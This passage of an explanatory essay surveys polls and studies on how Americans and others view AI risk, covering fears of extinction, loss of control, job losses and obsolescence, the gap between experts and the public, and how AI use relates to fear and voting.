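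Since then liberals and conservatives have moved apart. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61 per cent of liberals are concerned, up from 42 per cent in 2023, and 44 per cent of conservatives, almost the same as before. Films are unlikely to explain why only liberals changed, since both groups have watched the same films about killer robots for forty years. President Trump's opposition to slowing AI down is a more plausible explanation.

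### A study that found little fear

Most of the 402 Americans in Guingrich and Graziano's study, *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world", and they tended to agree more with positive statements about AI. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Hedrih (2026) reported on the study in March 2026 in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*.

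Guingrich and Graziano collected these answers in June 2023, almost three years before Hedrih's article. YouGov's respondents were not especially worried that year either, so the study and the polls agree more than their headlines suggest. In November 2023, 47 per cent were not very or not at all concerned about AI ending the human race, slightly more than the 43 per cent who were concerned.

The surveys' participants and wording can explain the remaining differences. Guingrich and Graziano's participants were paid volunteers from a research website, none of them over 65, so they were probably more comfortable with computers than the average American. Many people who disagree that AI *will* take over the world would agree that it might.

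In the study, participants who were lonelier or more neurotic (more prone to anxiety and low mood) had less favourable views of AI's effects on the world. The 2015 Chapman survey also found that people who feared AI tended to fear loneliness. Some of the fear of AI that pollsters record may therefore be general anxiety directed at a topical subject.

### Losing control

Americans agree much more about keeping control of AI than about whether they will lose it. The Associated Press and the research organization NORC surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). In a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, 86 per cent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful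 systems (AI Policy Institute, *The AI Safety Majority*, 2026).

Both questions are about priorities, and people can insist on strong safeguards without expecting a disaster. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) comes closer to measuring fear. Most Americans in that September poll were worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

However, when Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents doing so by themselves.

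People also want to keep control of machines that outperform them. eWeek's *Most Americans Now Say AI Will Do More Harm Than Good* reports another Quinnipiac poll, from March 2026, which asked about an AI that had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3 per cent would rely on the AI alone, and 81 per cent wanted both the AI and a human. Eighty per cent would refuse a job in which their direct supervisor was an AI program. The German participants in the study by Kieslich and colleagues had also found AI most threatening when it made the decisions.

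### Losing work

More people fear losing work than expect extinction, but the share also depends on whose work the pollster asks about. In Pew's June survey, 71 per cent of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next twenty years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. In Quinnipiac University Poll's March survey, the figure was almost the same, at 70 per cent, but only 30 per cent of employed people were concerned that AI could make their own job obsolete. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, said people seem more willing to predict "a tougher market" than to imagine themselves losing out.

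The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed about 1,300 adults for *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), twice that year. In February and March, 29 per cent were worried that they could lose their job or some of their hours because of AI. That figure resembles Quinnipiac's, but it is a share of all respondents, including the 30 per cent who had no job. Among those who were working, about 41 per cent were worried. The question also covered lost hours, which are a milder prospect than an obsolete job, so more people can imagine them.

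One person can fear both job losses and extinction. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks that run day and night. Then he brought up *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody". A pollster who asked him only about jobs or only about extinction would have recorded just one of these fears.

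### Becoming unnecessary or inferior

In their 2019 survey *Scary Robots*, Cave and colleagues described eight futures to members of the British public and asked how each made them feel. The futures were based on the four hopes and four fears that Cave and Dihal had found in fiction. Only two of the hopes, an easier life and a longer one, produced more excitement than concern. So people were uneasy about the other two hopes as well as all four fears.

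The newer polls don't repeat these eight questions, so they can't show whether fear of obsolescence or of an uprising has grown since 2019. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* and were somewhat surprised that artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human abilities, hardly appeared in them. The studies are largely about AI in general or its use in areas such as medicine, schools, policing and cars.

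A few survey questions come close to measuring the fear of becoming unnecessary. In June 2025, 50 per cent of YouGov's respondents were very concerned that people would depend more on technology, and 49 per cent that AI would diminish human creativity and drive.

The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked Americans more directly about human identity, and 64.4 per cent agreed that AI would make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not. This is close to the blurred line Mazlish wrote about. But 65.9 per cent agreed that AI would allow humanity to push beyond its current limits. If the same people answered both questions, at least 30 per cent must have agreed with both, so expecting a blurred boundary doesn't necessarily turn people against AI.

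None of these polls included a question about whether people fear that machines will judge them inferior, but two questions come close. YouGov regularly asks whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence, as Our World in Data explains, but a machine can surpass people without having any opinion of them. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, had people rate the statement "AI considers humans as a threat". That statement describes a machine that judges people to be dangerous, which is nearly the opposite of what Cutie thinks of Powell and Donovan.

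The polls therefore don't show whether the fear that this contempt inspires is common or rare. A pollster could find out by asking people how much it would bother them if a machine considered humans inferior but still obeyed them.

### Friendly robots and calm countries

*Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) compares Pew's American figures from 2025 with those from 24 other countries. Americans were more concerned than people in many of those countries.

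A popular explanation is that some cultures tell friendlier stories about robots. Japanese children grew up with Astro Boy, the kind-hearted robot of Osamu Tezuka's comics, while Americans had *The Terminator*. To test this properly, researchers would have to rate the robot stories people in each country know, measure fear in the same countries, and allow for differences in wealth, age and news coverage. The surveys described here don't do that, but they allow a rough check.

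In July 2019 Google and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 10,005 people in Australia, Canada, the United States, South Korea, France, Brazil, India and Nigeria. Kelley, Yang and colleagues sorted people's own descriptions of their feelings about AI into the four groups in the title of their paper, *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2021). According to Brauner and colleagues' summary, people in the richer countries mostly found AI worrying or futuristic, while people in the poorer countries were more enthusiastic. South Korea was unusual among the richer countries because people there stressed AI's usefulness.

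National wealth fits this pattern better than stories about friendly robots do, since Brazil and Nigeria are not well known for such stories. South Korea fits the idea about stories, but it is only one country, and the survey did not include Japan. Differences between the samples may also matter. The Indian and Nigerian respondents were on average about 30 years old and mostly men, while the Americans were on average 44 and mostly women. Kelley and colleagues add that online panels in poorer countries include too many city dwellers, and that people on Indian panels are especially likely to give the answer they think is wanted.

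News coverage of AI may be another cause, since Piper and Pearman found it much more negative in North America than in China, India and the Middle East. Brauner and colleagues also cite a large international study in which individual differences shaped people's views of AI more than culture did. The claim about friendly robots may still be right, but for now it is mostly an appealing guess.

### The public and the experts

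AI experts expect much more good from AI than the public does. In a 2024 Pew survey cited by The Next Web (2026), 56 per cent of AI experts thought AI would have a positive impact on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17 per cent of the public.

Brauner and colleagues compared the two groups in more detail, surveying 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic experts. They wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do, such as creating many jobs or acting according to moral concepts. Each participant rated 15 of them, chosen at random, for likelihood, risk and benefit. On the whole, the experts considered these developments more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. The groups broadly agreed about medical diagnosis and about criminals using AI, but not about letting AI decide court cases or make political decisions.

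Each participant rated 15 statements, so each statement received only about 25 expert ratings. That is too few to say much about any single statement, including the one that AI considers humans a threat, but the overall pattern draws on nearly 1,800 expert ratings.

One possible explanation for the gap is that experts know more. But Brauner and colleagues cite a study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT considered AI riskier, which casts doubt on this explanation. Another explanation, which could also be true, is that people who dislike AI seldom choose to work in it, and people who work in it have a career to defend.

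People can also be optimistic about AI in general and still fear a catastrophe. Someone who shares the median AI researcher's 2023 estimate of a 5 per cent chance of extinction can expect AI to cure diseases and create wealth, and would still tell a pollster that extinction is unlikely. The public makes similar distinctions. In Annenberg's spring survey, 57 per cent expected AI to help medical research, but only 17 per cent expected it to be good for the country overall.

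### Does using AI make people less afraid?

People who use AI a lot are less gloomy about it, but only on some subjects. Annenberg divided its June and July respondents into those who had not used AI in the past month, light users (up to a few times) and heavy users (many times or almost every day). The table shows how many in each group expected AI to have a negative impact over the next ten years.

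| Negative impact on | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Heavy users may think better of AI's effect on education because they have learned something from a chatbot. But they learn very little from daily use about where their data goes or whether their employer will still need them in ten years, and they are as pessimistic as everyone else about those subjects.

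These figures can't show that using AI reduces fear, because people who dislike AI have a good reason to avoid it. Between the two surveys, the share of non-users rose from 16 to 21 per cent, and the share of non-users who expected harm to the country rose from 46 to 54 per cent. If some disappointed users gave up AI during those months, non-users would have become more pessimistic as a group without anyone changing their mind. But the surveys included only 195 and 253 non-users, so the rise in pessimism may also be partly due to chance.

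*First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 220 participants in April 2023, when many people had never tried a chatbot. It compared participants who talked briefly to a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with participants who did not. Those who had talked to it were less afraid of the chatbot itself, enjoyed it more and had a more realistic idea of its abilities. They were also less afraid of AI in familiar settings such as medicine. Their fear of more abstract or speculative uses of AI did not change, and neither did their hopes for what AI might do for society.

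This fits the Annenberg figures quite well. A conversation with a polite and slightly clumsy program is poor evidence about a future superintelligence. A better chatbot might have the opposite effect. In an early YouGov poll about threats to humanity, 63 per cent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 37 per cent of those who never used them. Heavy users were also the most alarmed by the article about social networks for AI agents.

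Many more Americans use AI now than in the summer of 2023, but the share who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about it was 52 per cent in both 2023 and 2026.

### From fear to votes

Most Americans tell pollsters they want strict rules for AI. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Support for stopping development depends on which alternatives a poll offers. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on powerful AI, found that just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had shown that advanced AI was safe. In Politico's poll, 48 per cent thought AI had become advanced enough to justify a pause. When Quinnipiac offered four choices, 30 per cent wanted to stop and 47 per cent preferred to slow down.

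People can easily support a rule on AI in a survey, but few seem to base their vote on it. Jain compares AI with abortion. Ending the national right to abortion had long been unpopular, but polls gave little idea of how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it in 2022. If AI follows the same course, something will have to go badly wrong before fear of it changes how many people vote. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with Jain, worries that it will take a crisis.

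Between Annenberg's two surveys, taken four months apart, opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area rose from 49 to 61 per cent, while the share who expected AI to harm the country did not rise. Unlike a superintelligence, a data centre has a physical location, may raise the neighbours' electricity bills, and can be refused permission by a local council. Ortutay and Sanders reported in October that data centres had taken a prominent role in major races before the November midterm elections. However, people who vote for a candidate because he or she opposes a data centre are not necessarily afraid of superior machines.

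Voters who are afraid of AI also have no obvious party to support. About four in ten Americans trust neither Democrats nor Republicans to handle it, and only about half of each party's supporters think their own party would do better. Americans trust the industry even less. In a Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The share of adults under 30 with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30 to 20 per cent in a year, according to Gallup (2026).

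In 2019 many of the people Cave and colleagues surveyed felt they had no influence over how AI developed. According to appraisal theory, that feeling should make a threat more frightening, but it also gives people less reason to vote or campaign. Theusch, the truck driver who thought of *The Terminator*, expected AI to keep evolving and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."
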